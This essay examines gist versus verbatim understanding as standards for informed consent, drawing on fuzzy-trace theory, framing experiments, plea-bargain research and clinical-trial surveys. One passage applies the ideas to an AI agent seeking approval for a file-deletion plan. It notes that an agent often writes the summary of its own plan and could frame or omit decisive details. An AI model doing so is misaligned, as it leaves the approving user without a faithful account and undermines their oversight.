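# Gist and Verbatim Understanding as Standards for Informed Approval

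## What gist and verbatim understanding are, and what approval requires

Informed consent is permission that a person gives after learning what they are agreeing to. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enroll someone in a clinical trial. Similarly, some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) now propose a plan and wait for the user to approve or reject it. People who give these kinds of approval often forget or never take in much of the detail, but many could still say roughly what they agreed to. Psychologists call the bottom-line meaning of information for a person *gist*, and the exact words, numbers or steps *verbatim detail*.

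Carotid endarterectomy clears a narrowed artery in the neck to lower the patient's chance of a stroke, but the operation can itself cause one. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that this happens in 2% of cases. A week later, one remembers the risk as 5%, and the other remembers that there was no risk. The second patient's answer is closer to 2%, but that patient no longer knows that the operation could cause a stroke, which is the main thing to know before agreeing to it. The first patient has made a verbatim error but kept the gist.

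Wilhelms and Reyna (2013), in *Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit*, use the same operation, with 10% as the misremembered figure, and cite Reyna and Hamilton's *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk* (2001) as the source. Wilhelms and Reyna hold that the patient who recalls no risk cannot give truly informed consent, and they call getting the gist "the essential element of informed consent". This strong claim rests on a particular theory of memory.

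### Where the distinction comes from

Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, defines verbatim memory as memory for surface form and gist memory as memory for essential meaning, regardless of form. Suppose someone hears "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table." Verbatim memory holds the two sentences, while gist memory holds the scene they describe. Because the bird is under the table in that scene, the listener may later wrongly feel sure of having heard "The bird is under the table."

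Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, drew this distinction well before anyone applied it to medical decisions. Reyna credits Walter Kintsch's 1974 book *The Representation of Meaning in Memory* as an early influence. The usual assumption at the time was that people store the wording, extract the meaning from it and then let the wording fade. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd broke with that assumption in fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store gist and verbatim detail separately and roughly in parallel. The theory also offered a way out of a quarrel among memory researchers. One camp thought that people rebuild memories out of meaning, the other that memory consists of learned associations, and each had results that the other could not explain. Two kinds of memory trace would account for both sets of results. (This is Reyna's own telling, and she is a party to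 the quarrel.)

Reyna had also worked with Amos Tversky, a founder of the psychology of risky choice, and the theory was extended to decisions. Its central claim about decisions is that adults mostly decide from gist, even when they have the exact figures. They start with the crudest gist and move to a more precise one only if the crude one does not distinguish the options. Much of the support comes from framing experiments, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses.

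### Levels of gist

Gist comes at several levels. The crudest is categorical, such as whether there is any risk of a stroke. The next is ordinal, such as whether the risk is low or high, or larger with surgery than without. The exact figure is verbatim detail. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a study of influenza vaccination, deliberately used the cruder levels. Respondents rated the overall risk of a flu vaccine, for them, as none, low, medium or high.

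A person can understand a risk correctly at one level and misunderstand it at another. Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001), in *The Role of Risk and Benefit Perception in Informed Consent for Surgery*, surveyed 71 patients on a waiting list for carotid endarterectomy, a month after their first consultation. The local risk of stroke from the operation was 2%, but the patients' estimates ranged from 0% to 65%. Someone who says 65% knows that the operation could cause a stroke, and so is right at the categorical level, but mistakes a small risk for a very large one. Some patients even thought the operation's risk was greater than the reduction in risk they expected from it, which on its face would leave no reason to have it. Lloyd and colleagues concluded that most of the patients had failed to understand the risks and benefits, and reported that some of the data seemed to contradict fuzzy-trace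 theory. A claim that a patient has the gist is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of understanding and what the gist is about.

Gist also depends on a person's circumstances and on what they know and care about. Reyna points out that a 20% chance of rain is low but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. Wilhelms and Reyna suggest that a patient who learns that HIV is a virus can more easily understand why it is incurable and will remember this longer.

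*Discounting a Surgical Risk* (Schwartz, 2012) describes an invented case in which a patient approves surgery without understanding the decision. A teacher has a lump in her thyroid that may be cancerous. Her surgeon recommends removing part of the gland and mentions a "very rare" risk to the nerve that serves the vocal cords. The teacher agrees, and the operation damages her voice. She then finds an article that puts the risk at 4% and says she would never have gone ahead had she known. Schwartz thinks the real failure was her lack of understanding, not the missing number. She had not grasped that losing her voice was a real possibility, or that she faced a hard choice between surgery now and another biopsy, each with drawbacks.

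A patient could repeat the words "very rare" perfectly without understanding the risk. Schwartz notes that European Union guidelines reserved "rare" for risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while lay people in one study took a "rare" side effect to mean anything from a 0% to a 70% chance. Verbatim detail can therefore be a word as well as a number, and a vague word does not by itself convey the gist.

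But the teacher's own complaint counts against Schwartz. If the figure of 4% would have changed her mind, it was a *decisive detail*, meaning one that would change the approver's decision if the approver knew it. Schwartz's best reply is that the number would have worked by giving her the gist, and that a blunt warning (you teach for a living, and you could lose your voice) would have worked as well. That seems right for her, but it is less convincing for a patient who would accept a 1% risk and refuse a 4% one.

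### Disclosure, capacity, understanding and valid approval

"Informed consent" can refer to what the surgeon told the teacher or to what the teacher understood, and in this case the two differed. *Disclosure* is what the party seeking approval must tell the approver, the person with the authority to approve or refuse the action. *Capacity* is the approver's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. *Understanding* is what the approver actually grasped on that occasion. A *valid approval* authorizes the action. It requires more than disclosure, capacity and understanding, because a patient who understands everything but signs under a relative's threats has not authorized the treatment.

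People often fail to understand what they are approving, even when they have been given the information or are capable of understanding it. A surgeon can give a flawless explanation to a patient too sedated to follow it, and a capable adult can skim the consent form. Edelson and Reyna (2023), in *Providing the Gist of Medical Expertise in the Context of Laws*, argue that more disclosure can even reduce understanding. They discuss a decision aid for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that takes parents through nine pages of facts and gives two bullet points to a one-in-a-million complication. In their view, parents who finish it without seeing that the diseases are far more dangerous than the vaccine are not informed.

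It is not settled whether a valid approval requires actual understanding, and courts and statutes set their own rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives a checklist that many health professionals use: the person has capacity, someone discloses the relevant information, the person understands it, and the person chooses voluntarily. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, names only disclosure, a competent patient and a voluntary choice. If a capable adult heard about the neck operation's risk of stroke but came away convinced that there was none, their consent could be valid under Appelbaum's formula, read literally, but not under the four-part checklist.

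The standard for capacity is deliberately low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any acceptable account must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. Appelbaum would find only people at the very bottom of the range incapable, with a stricter test where the consequences are grave. Capacity therefore cannot require exact recall. If patients had to remember the figure of 2% to have capacity, a surgeon would have to find many patients on an ordinary waiting list incapable. A capable patient who has misunderstood needs a better explanation, while a patient without capacity needs treatment for whatever is clouding their thinking, such as fever or sedation, or, if that fails, someone else to decide.

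Assessors of capacity usually look for four abilities, a list that goes back at least to *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988):

- understanding the relevant information
- appreciating one's situation and its consequences, which includes believing that the information applies to oneself
- reasoning about the options
- expressing a choice

Spelling out the criteria can help physicians agree. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians rated videotaped assessments and agreed no better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46.

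The gist standard applies mainly to understanding. Appelbaum describes the patient's task as grasping the "fundamental meaning" of what the physician said, which the physician tests by asking for a paraphrase. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, the most widely used formal instrument, works the same way. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease* used a version that gives two points for an adequate answer, one for a partly sufficient answer and none for an insufficient one. Capacity assessment therefore already leans toward gist, but it covers many topics: the illness, the purpose of the treatment, its benefits and risks, the alternatives, and what happens if the patient does nothing.

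Appreciation also matters, because gist is what information means to a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman with dementia and gangrenous feet who can state that her surgeons want to amputate and think she may die otherwise, but who then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She knows the facts and could probably paraphrase them, but she does not apply them to her own future. *Assessment of decisional capacity* found that some instruments test appreciation by checking whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, others by checking whether they can anticipate the consequences of a decision, and several do both. A person must also be able to reason and express a choice, however much detail they have retained.

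### The two standards, applied to an AI plan

Under the *gist standard*, an approval is adequately informed if the approver correctly grasps the bottom-line meaning of the decision. The *verbatim standard* also requires the approver to grasp the specific facts, figures or steps. A patient who can recite "2%" without realizing that the operation could cause a stroke therefore meets neither standard. Both standards concern what the patient understands and don't determine what the surgeon has to disclose. Edelson and Reyna, for instance, want patients to receive the gist together with easy access to the details behind it.

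The researchers behind *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* have carried the distinction over to automated systems. They argue that users need the gist of a system's output, or the means to extract it, because the literal data alone will not tell them what it means. Suppose the manager of a small firm asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent proposes this plan:

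1. List every file that nobody has opened for 24 months.
2. Copy those files to an archive.
3. Delete the originals from the shared drive.
4. Delete the archive after 90 days.

Under the gist standard, the manager must understand that old files will be permanently deleted unless someone retrieves them within a few months, and that keeping the archive or leaving the drive alone are also options. The verbatim standard also requires knowing the 24-month cutoff, the 90 days, what each step does and probably which files are on the list. A manager who remembers 60 days instead of 90 is like the patient who remembers 5%, but one who thinks the agent is moving old files into storage is like the patient who remembers no risk, even if they can quote step 2 word for word.

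Suppose the list includes signed contracts that the firm must keep for seven years but nobody opens. The manager understands that old files will be deleted and approves, but would have refused after seeing that folder's name. A defender of the gist standard can reply that the manager never had the right gist, since "this destroys our contracts" is the essential meaning of the plan. That is fair, but if every overlooked detail that turns out to matter is added to the gist afterwards, no approval based on a correct gist can go wrong, and the standard becomes empty. Someone has to settle beforehand what the approver must get right. The medical list is a reasonable model: what the plan is for, what it will change, what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing.

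The contracts also show that a manager who reads only a summary can reach the right gist only if it is a *faithful summary*, one that doesn't omit or distort any decisive detail. The agent whose plan is up for approval often writes that summary.

### Three questions in one

"Is gist enough?" can mean three things. The first is whether people decide well from gist or would choose better with exact figures and steps, which is a question for experiments. The second is whether people can get the right gist from a consent form, a conversation or an agent's summary. The estimates of up to 65% suggest that they may fail to, even for one risk of one operation. The third is whether a correct gist makes an approval valid, which is a question about what people owe each other and what the law requires.

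Wilhelms and Reyna move quickly from the first of these meanings to the last. They observe that adults rely on gist when they decide, and conclude that informed consent essentially requires gist. The conclusion does not follow from the observation. For example, a surgeon who conceals the 2% figure from a patient who asks for it has arguably wronged that patient, even if the patient knows that the operation could cause a stroke and would have made the same choice knowing the number.

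## Laboratory experiments on memory, risk and choice

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments that bear on whether people decide from gist and whether they decide well when they do. Many come from Reyna's own laboratory, so it matters which results outsiders have replicated.

### Memory for details and grasp of meaning

Reyna and Barbara Kiernan tested whether people work out the meaning of a text from their memory of its words. If they did, those who remembered the words best would also remember the meaning best. The researchers presented sentences and later asked people which items on a new list they had met before. Some items were the original sentences, while others were new but fitted the meaning, like "The bird is under the table." Reyna reports that after a short delay the two kinds of recognition were statistically independent, so knowing that someone had recognized the original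 sentence did not help to predict whether they would also mistake the new one for an original. More than a dozen experiments by various investigators gave the same result.

The relation changed with time. A week later, people who accepted an original sentence tended to accept its paraphrase too, presumably because they remembered only the gist, which both sentences fitted. When the experimenters repeated the sentences and tested people sooner, the relation reversed, because people who remembered the exact wording well used it to accept the original and reject the paraphrase. A single kind of memory could not easily produce all three patterns from the same sentences.

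Detail can even interfere with reasoning. Reyna describes problems in which people gave better answers when the numbers were removed, and in which people who remembered the numbers worse reasoned better. But in these problems the numbers suggested the wrong answer while the gist supported the right one. The results therefore show that detail sometimes misleads, but not that people are usually better off without it.

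The timing of a test matters when judging consent. A patient who cannot give the 2% figure a week after a consultation has lost a verbatim memory, which fades quickly and may have played little part in the decision. If the patient is tested five minutes after hearing the figure, a correct answer may reflect memory of the wording alone. Reyna adds that people rely on mental representations even when the information is in front of them, so patients who have the form at hand will not necessarily use its details to decide.

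### The disease problem

Much of the evidence on choice comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine a disease that will probably kill 600 people and choose between two programs. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chooses between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

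The expected value of an option is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

- Lives saved: 200 for certain, against (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200
- Deaths: 400 for certain, against (2/3 × 600) + (1/3 × 0) = 400

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so all four options have the same expected outcome, and someone who went by expected value alone would have no preference. But according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, about 75% of the people who read about lives saved chose the sure program, while most people who read about deaths chose the gamble. The review describes the effect as reliable and reported in hundreds of papers.

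Kahneman and Tversky explained this reversal with prospect theory, which attributes it to how people perceive the numbers, with each additional life saved or lost feeling smaller than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving a number of people feels as good as the square root of that number. Saving 200 is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so people prefer the sure program. On the same scale for deaths, losing 400 people feels as bad as 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels as bad as 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

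According to fuzzy-trace theory, the numbers have little effect on these choices. People try the simplest gist first, and here it is enough to separate the options. The sure program saves some people, while the gamble saves some or possibly none. Saving some is better than saving none, so people choose the sure program. When the outcomes are described as deaths, some people die for certain under the sure program, while some or possibly none die under the gamble. Nobody dying is better than some people dying, so people choose the gamble.

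In prospect theory, the "two-thirds chance of saving nobody" contributes 2/3 × 0 = 0 to the gamble's value, so removing it should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, that zero produces the whole framing effect. Reyna and Brainerd therefore focused people on one half of the gamble at a time, and gave the other half in the introduction so that everyone had the same information.

| What the choice shows (lives-saved wording) | Prospect theory predicts | Fuzzy-trace theory predicts | Result |
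|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | Usual effect | No effect | Little or no effect |
| 200 saved, or the full gamble | Usual effect | Usual effect | Usual effect |
| 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved | Usual effect, perhaps larger | Larger effect | Larger effect |

Other researchers also found, in several languages, that the effect shrinks or disappears when the zero outcome is left out. Two more of Reyna's results support the same conclusion. The effect was larger when vague phrases replaced the numbers, so that participants chose between "some saved" and "some probability" that some are saved or none are. The effect disappeared when participants learned that their choice would be carried out many times, which in practice rules out saving nobody.

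### "Exactly 200" or "at least 200"

David Mandel has offered a simpler explanation. When people read that 200 people will be saved, they may take it to mean *at least* 200, since nothing has been said about the other 400. As the blog Data Colada explains the argument, more than 200 people are then saved under the sure program in one wording, and more than 400 die under it in the other. Anyone who reads it that way is right to prefer the sure program in the first case and avoid it in the second, so their choices would show no bias for gist to explain.

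In a 2014 experiment, Mandel asked participants how they had understood the figures, and most had read the figure in the sure option as "at least" that number. Mandel and Kapler recount in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) that the framing effect appeared among those participants but not among those who had read the figures as exact.

Mandel's hypothesis can also explain some of the results in the table. If the gamble mentions only a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved, people may read that as "at least two-thirds", which makes the gamble look worse than it is. The version with vague phrases doesn't rule out the hypothesis either, because "some" naturally means "at least some". The results from repeating the choice many times are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because "at least 200" would still make the sure program better on every repetition.

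Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) replied in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*. They gave framing problems to 648 students and 259 certified public accountants, with instructions stressing that every figure was exact, so that $10 could be neither $9 nor $11. Each person received one problem about gains and one about losses, one about a disease and the other about a business. Students took the gamble 30% of the time for gains and 65% for losses, while accountants took it 42% and 78% of the time.

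An instruction at the start does not prove that everyone followed it, and Mandel's result depended on sorting people by how they had actually read the problem. Reyna and colleagues reply that people who interpret the two wordings as equivalent still show the effect, which directly contradicts Mandel's finding. They cite an earlier experiment from their own group.

Outside researchers have mostly agreed with Reyna that the effect survives careful wording. Joe and Leif (2013), who blog at Data Colada, ran a replication, reported in *Exactly*, and found that the effect persisted when they added the word "exactly". A 2026 replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that it also survives when the options are fully described. The "at least" reading probably strengthens the effect in some people without being the whole cause. But these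 replications do not establish that gist is the cause either. Describing the sure program completely means stating that 200 people are saved and 400 are not, which arguably blurs the contrast between some and none that fuzzy-trace theory relies on.

### When the numbers do count

Reyna and colleagues also used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $1.39 million on average. In the second, people choose between an 11% chance of $1 million, worth $110,000 on average, and a 10% chance of $5 million, worth $500,000. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so someone with consistent preferences would choose the safer option both times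 or the riskier option both times.

Among the students, 54% took the riskier option in the first choice and 90% in the second. The accountants went from 55% to 85%. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the change to the level of gist people need. In the first choice, only the gamble might leave them with nothing, which favors the certain million. In the second, both options might leave them with nothing, so people can't use that crude gist to choose between them. They compare sizes instead, and $5 million is plainly more than $1 million, while 10% is about the same as 11%.

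But more than half of both groups took the gamble in the first choice, even though it carried a chance of winning nothing. Far fewer people gambled for a gain in the disease and business problems, where the averages were equal, so the extra $390,000 influenced some people. Verbatim detail can therefore change decisions when it clearly favors one side, as fuzzy-trace theory itself predicts.

People also differ in ways the averages don't show. In the framing problems, 42% of the students and 49% of the accountants chose the safe option both times or the gamble both times. Among those who switched, the usual pattern was about four times as common as its opposite in students and more than five times as common in accountants. People mostly lean toward gist, but it would be wrong to assume that any particular patient decides this way.

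### Age and expertise

Reyna's studies suggest that such inconsistencies increase as children grow up and learn arithmetic, contrary to what most people would expect. Preschoolers who could see the prizes roughly weighed amounts against chances, and chose much the same whether the experimenters described the outcome as a gain or a loss. From about second grade, children tended to go for the larger prize. The adult pattern started to appear in early adolescence, first for small amounts, such as one prize for certain against an even chance of two. When the choice was between 30 prizes for certain and a chance of 60, adolescents still went for the larger prize.

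A reasoning task suggests how knowledge might increase some errors with age. Told that Paul is taller than Harry and Harry is taller than Sam, young children generally see that Paul is taller than Sam. Told that Paul is Harry's friend and Harry is Sam's friend, they correctly say that Paul need not be Sam's friend. Older children get the friendship question wrong more often because they know how friendships usually work. However, the evidence on framing is less consistent than Reyna's account suggests. *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* (2014) describes findings on how framing effects develop with age as mixed.

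In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna, Chick and colleagues gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 problems in both gain and loss wordings. The agents showed the largest framing effects, and the other adults were at least as biased as the students. The agents also felt more confident in their choices than the students did. A manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory made the students look as biased as the agents, which suggests that the agents had no special defect.

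Only 36 agents took part, all from one federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. People who join such an agency may have differed from students to begin with, although Reyna says that the gap remained after allowing for sensation seeking and other factors. The accountants, a much larger group of experts, showed about the same effect as students, with a difference between gains and losses of 36 percentage points compared with 35. Among the students, the effect was larger for those who did well on three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The difference was 19 points for students who solved none of them and 44 for those who solved all three. Together, these studies give good evidence that skill and reflection do not remove framing effects, but much weaker evidence that expertise enlarges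 them.

One argument for the gist standard is that, if capable and experienced people mostly decide from gist, a rule requiring exact recall would hold patients to a way of thinking that good decision-makers tend to leave behind. The best evidence that they do decide this way comes from Reyna's studies of emergency medicine. Expert cardiologists used less information than other physicians and sorted patients more crudely, as either at risk of a heart attack or not, yet they were better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Reyna's team checked this against what happened to the patients over the following year.

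The same experiments also count against the gist standard. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved and someone who reads that 400 will die both have a correct gist of the program, but they would give opposite answers. A rule that requires only a correct gist would accept both answers, so whoever words the request can influence which one they get. A surgeon can tell patients that 98% of them will avoid a stroke or that 2% will have one, and an AI agent that describes its own plan has the same choice. Requiring the approver to understand that some people could live and some could die under either program should help, but framing effects persist even when descriptions are complete.

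Experts can also get the gist wrong. Reyna reports in *How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk* (2004) that physicians and other health professionals overestimated how well condoms protect against sexually transmitted infections. They thought of these infections as spreading through fluids, which condoms block, and overlooked those that spread through skin contact, even though they knew about them. Reyna's group, quoted in *The Psychologist*, wrote that the growing role of meaning "enhances global performance but also has predictable pitfalls".

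### "Logical, but incompetent"

Rebecca Helm and Valerie Reyna studied plea bargains, in which a defendant gives up a trial and pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. They concluded in 2017 that if relying on gist is the more mature way to decide, then perhaps approval from people who rely on details should cause concern.

*Reported Experiences with Plea Bargaining* (Reed, Franz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a defendant who can plead guilty to a misdemeanor, a minor crime, and receive one year of probation. At trial, the defendant faces an 80% chance of conviction for a felony, a serious crime, also with one year of probation. Based only on the expected length of probation, trial is better, since 80% of a year is less than a year. Someone who relies on gist sees a felony record as different in kind from a misdemeanor and takes the plea.

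This calculation leaves out the harm of a felony record. Suppose the defendant thinks that a record is as bad as five extra years of probation. The average penalty from going to trial is then 0.8 × (1 + 5) = 4.8 years, against one year for the plea, so the arithmetic and the gist both favor the plea. Helm and Reyna would object that no number of misdemeanors adds up to a felony. But if that were true, an innocent defendant who cared most about avoiding a felony should plead guilty to a misdemeanor to escape even a 1% chance of a felony conviction, and few defense lawyers would call that good judgment.

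Helm and Reyna asked 410 adults to make hypothetical plea decisions, 210 from Cornell University's participant pool and 200 from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They looked at how much each person's choices depended on the chance of conviction, the length of the sentences, the charge, and whether the person was guilty in the scenario. They used a separate set of risky-choice framing problems to infer gist or verbatim reasoning, counting the usual framing effect as a sign of relying on gist.

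Helm and Reyna made three predictions about people who rely more on verbatim detail. Palo Alto University's *Cognitive Processing Style May Represent a Threat to Making Competent Plea Decisions*, which quotes their paper at length, reports that two held. These people's choices depended less on guilt or innocence and, when conviction was unlikely, less on the distinction between a felony and a misdemeanor. The third prediction, that they would respond more to differences in sentence length, failed. Helm and Reyna also found that people who relied on verbatim detail took guilt into account less often even when they said it was important to them. They suggest that such people could be called "logical, but incompetent" because their decisions do not reflect their values.

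The failed prediction, about sentence length, weakens the study more than a score of two out of three suggests, because it was the only one that expected verbatim reasoners to respond more strongly. The other two predicted that they would respond less to guilt and to the charge, but so would a participant who was bored or clicking at random. That participant would also show little framing effect and so might be mistaken for a verbatim reasoner. Without the sentence-length result, it is hard to be sure that the study identified people who reason precisely rather than people who were not paying much attention. Someone who systematically reversed the usual framing pattern would be easier to distinguish from a careless participant.

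The plea study's measure is also odd because it counts consistent choices toward being a verbatim reasoner and so, potentially, toward being incompetent. Someone who chooses the same way whether the problem mentions lives or deaths passes the standard test of consistency, and Reyna's own papers call framing effects irrational. If Mandel is even partly right, the framing problems also sort people by whether they read "200" as "at least 200", which has no obvious connection with competence to plead guilty.

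The decisions were hypothetical. About half of the participants had a past conviction or admitted to an offense from a list that included underage drinking, but only 33 said that they or a close relative had faced a real plea decision. Later work supports the broader idea that categories matter in plea decisions. *Developing a Model of Guilty Plea Decision-Making* proposed that defendants respond to changes such as a low chance of conviction becoming a moderate one. In *Extending the Fuzzy-Trace Theory Informed Model of Guilty Plea Decision Making*, Helm and Zottoli found that people asked to imagine being innocent mostly ignored small improvements in an offer, but pleaded guilty much more often once it passed certain "break points". These participants were also imagining their situation, and the finding describes how people decide, not whether those who decide differently are incompetent.

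Relying on gist can also be dangerous. Reed and colleagues point out that a prosecutor can reduce the decision to getting out of jail now or staying there until trial, and a parent with nobody else to look after the children may then accept a bad offer. They also surveyed 43 people who had actually been offered a plea on a felony charge. One, who had faced 25 years to life, thought it better to be a "sex offender" at home than in prison. That person understood the gist clearly and accurately, but was under enormous pressure to plead guilty regardless of guilt. Reed and colleagues also stress that nobody reasons purely from gist or verbatim detail, so a court could not sort defendants into two types.

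Helm and Reyna's evidence raises a reasonable worry that a defendant can recite the terms of a plea deal without understanding what a felony record would mean for them, but it does not justify treating a reasoning style as a lack of capacity. A lawyer could ask the defendant how they would feel about having a felony record for the rest of their life. If the defendant then changes their mind, they were already capable and needed a prompt. If they still want the trial, they may simply be willing to take the risk.

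### From a correct gist to a good decision

Fuzzy-trace theory holds that a good decision requires more than a correct gist. In Reyna's 2004 account, a person must represent the situation, retrieve the values or principles that apply to it, and apply them without getting muddled. Even in the disease problem, a person who knows that one program saves some people and the other might save none has no reason to choose between them until they also recall that saving some people is better than saving none.

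Brust-Renck, Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *A Fuzzy-Trace Theory Account of Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk-Taking*, found that values also matter outside the laboratory. They asked 826 people about the risks of flu and flu vaccination and whether they had been vaccinated in the past year. People who reported more risk behaved more cautiously when the questions were broad, but took more risks when the questions were specific or asked for numbers, perhaps because they were then thinking of their own past behavior. Agreement with simple values, such as that getting the vaccine is better than risking the flu, had the strongest link with behavior and intentions. Some of that link is unsurprising, since agreeing with this statement is close to saying that one would get vaccinated.

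The last step can fail even when a person has the facts and the right values. Reyna gave 82 physicians a problem about a disease that affects 10% of patients. The test is positive for 80% of people who have the disease and negative for 80% of those who do not. Reyna asked them whether a patient who tests positive has closer to a 30% or a 70% chance of having the disease. Of every 100 patients, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 90 without it, 18 also test positive. This means 8 of the 26 positive results are correct, or about 31%, so the right answer is 30%. Only 31% of the physicians chose it, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

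A patient who made the same mistake might agree to surgery because they believed they were probably ill. They could still know that the test is usually right, that the operation is risky and that they would accept the risk only if they were likely to have the disease. Reyna regards such mistakes as bookkeeping errors and says that people easily correct them when someone keeps the groups separate. Telling the patient that 8 out of 26 people with a positive result have the disease would separate the groups, and in this case the exact numbers give the patient the right gist, that they are probably healthy.

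## Surveys of what people understood when they consented

People in the framing experiments could see the whole problem when they chose. Patients choose after a conversation and a consent form, often while ill or frightened, and many do badly when researchers ask them days or months later what they understood. Under the gist standard, how much this matters depends on whether they forgot a detail or never grasped what they were agreeing to.

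### Misremembered surgical risks

The carotid patients whom Lloyd and colleagues surveyed got the 2% figure wrong, and their estimates of their risk of a stroke without surgery also differed significantly from what the surgeon had told them. Lloyd's group reported separately that 56 patients waiting for this operation put that risk at 57% on average, when the surgeons had quoted 22%.

In an article on surgical risk in the same issue of *Medical Decision Making*, Reyna and Hamilton argued that people reason from the meaning they took away, so asking them to recall the figure tests the wrong memory. Wilhelms and Reyna later restated this argument. It would be a reason to excuse an answer of 5%, but it is less helpful in judging an answer of 65%.

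Carotid surgery also trades a small risk now for a lower risk later. A patient who puts the operation's risk at 10% and the risk without it at 57% has both figures wrong but still understands the trade. The patients who thought the operation added more risk than it removed apparently did not understand it.

Something besides memory probably affected the patients' estimates. Patients who expected more risk from the operation also tended to expect more benefit (a weak correlation of 0.29), whereas earlier research had found that people who see more risk in something usually see less benefit in it. When Lloyd and colleagues asked some of the patients again on the day before surgery, their estimates of both risk and benefit had risen. Perhaps people who have agreed to a frightening operation come to expect more benefit from it, so that the choice makes sense to them.

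Some surgical patients miss the gist even when it involves no numbers. HealthDay's *Does Informed Consent Before Heart Procedure Actually Inform?* (2019) describes a study of patients about to have a clogged heart artery opened. About 60% of those with coronary artery disease thought the procedure would cure it.

### Cancer patients who thought the treatment was proven

Reyna and Hamilton's argument gives reason to discount worrying surveys that asked mostly about figures, but surveys of clinical trial participants often did not. Steven Joffe and colleagues (2001) sent a questionnaire to US cancer patients who had recently joined a trial, and 207 replied, typically about two weeks after consenting. The researchers asked about the basic ideas of a trial and deliberately left out the details of risks and procedures.

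Millum and Bromwich recount in *Informed Consent* that 29% of these patients wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had "been proven to be the best treatment" for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Thirty-eight percent thought the trial carried no risks beyond those of standard treatment, and 26% were unsure.

Patients could answer both questions without knowing a number or a technical term. Researchers run a trial because nobody yet knows whether the new treatment is better. A patient who thinks it is already proven believes they are accepting the best available care, when they have agreed to help find out whether it is. This is the same kind of mistake as believing that the neck operation cannot cause a stroke. The patients who answered "unsure" are a milder case because they held no false belief, but they apparently didn't understand why the trial was needed.

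Most patients understood other parts of the gist. All but two of 204 patients knew they could have refused, about 90% knew they could withdraw, and 71% knew they might not benefit.

Some apparent errors may only reflect how patients read the statements. One statement was that all the treatments in the trial were standard for the patient's type of cancer, and the right answer was to disagree. In the randomized trials, 18 of the 29 patients receiving standard treatment agreed, compared with 10 of the 29 receiving the new treatment. Those 18 may have been correctly describing their own care.

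Researchers call the underlying mistake the *therapeutic misconception*. Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described it in 1987 as the belief that every aspect of a research project exists to benefit the participant directly. In fact, the needs of the research determine some decisions that a doctor would normally make for the patient's sake. For example, researchers may assign treatments at random.

Joffe and colleagues put the same questions to the staff who had obtained the patients' consent. Only 46% of the 61 who replied agreed that trials are mainly for the benefit of future patients, compared with 75% of the patients. This is a problem for grading patients against the official answer. But the staff did much better on the two questions that Millum and Bromwich single out, as 82% knew that the treatment was unproven and 71% recognized the added risk.

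### Three decades of trials

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. The table lists the results, with a judgment of what a participant who didn't understand would be missing.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did | What the others were missing |
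|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | Gist |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | Gist |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | Gist |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | Gist or detail, depending on the question |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | Gist, unless the question was technical |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | Gist or detail, depending on the question |
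| Confidentiality | 66.2% | Mostly detail |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | Gist |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | Gist |
| Success was uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | Gist |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | Detail, if they knew that there were risks |
| Placebo | 53.3% | Gist |
| Randomization | 52.1% | Gist |

Participants understood randomization and placebo least well. The method of randomizing and the word "placebo" are details, but someone who doesn't know that chance will pick their treatment, or that they may get a dummy pill, has missed much of what makes joining a trial different from seeing a doctor. On this sorting, most of what participants failed to understand was gist, so these figures don't support the idea that people forget the details of a trial and keep the point of it.

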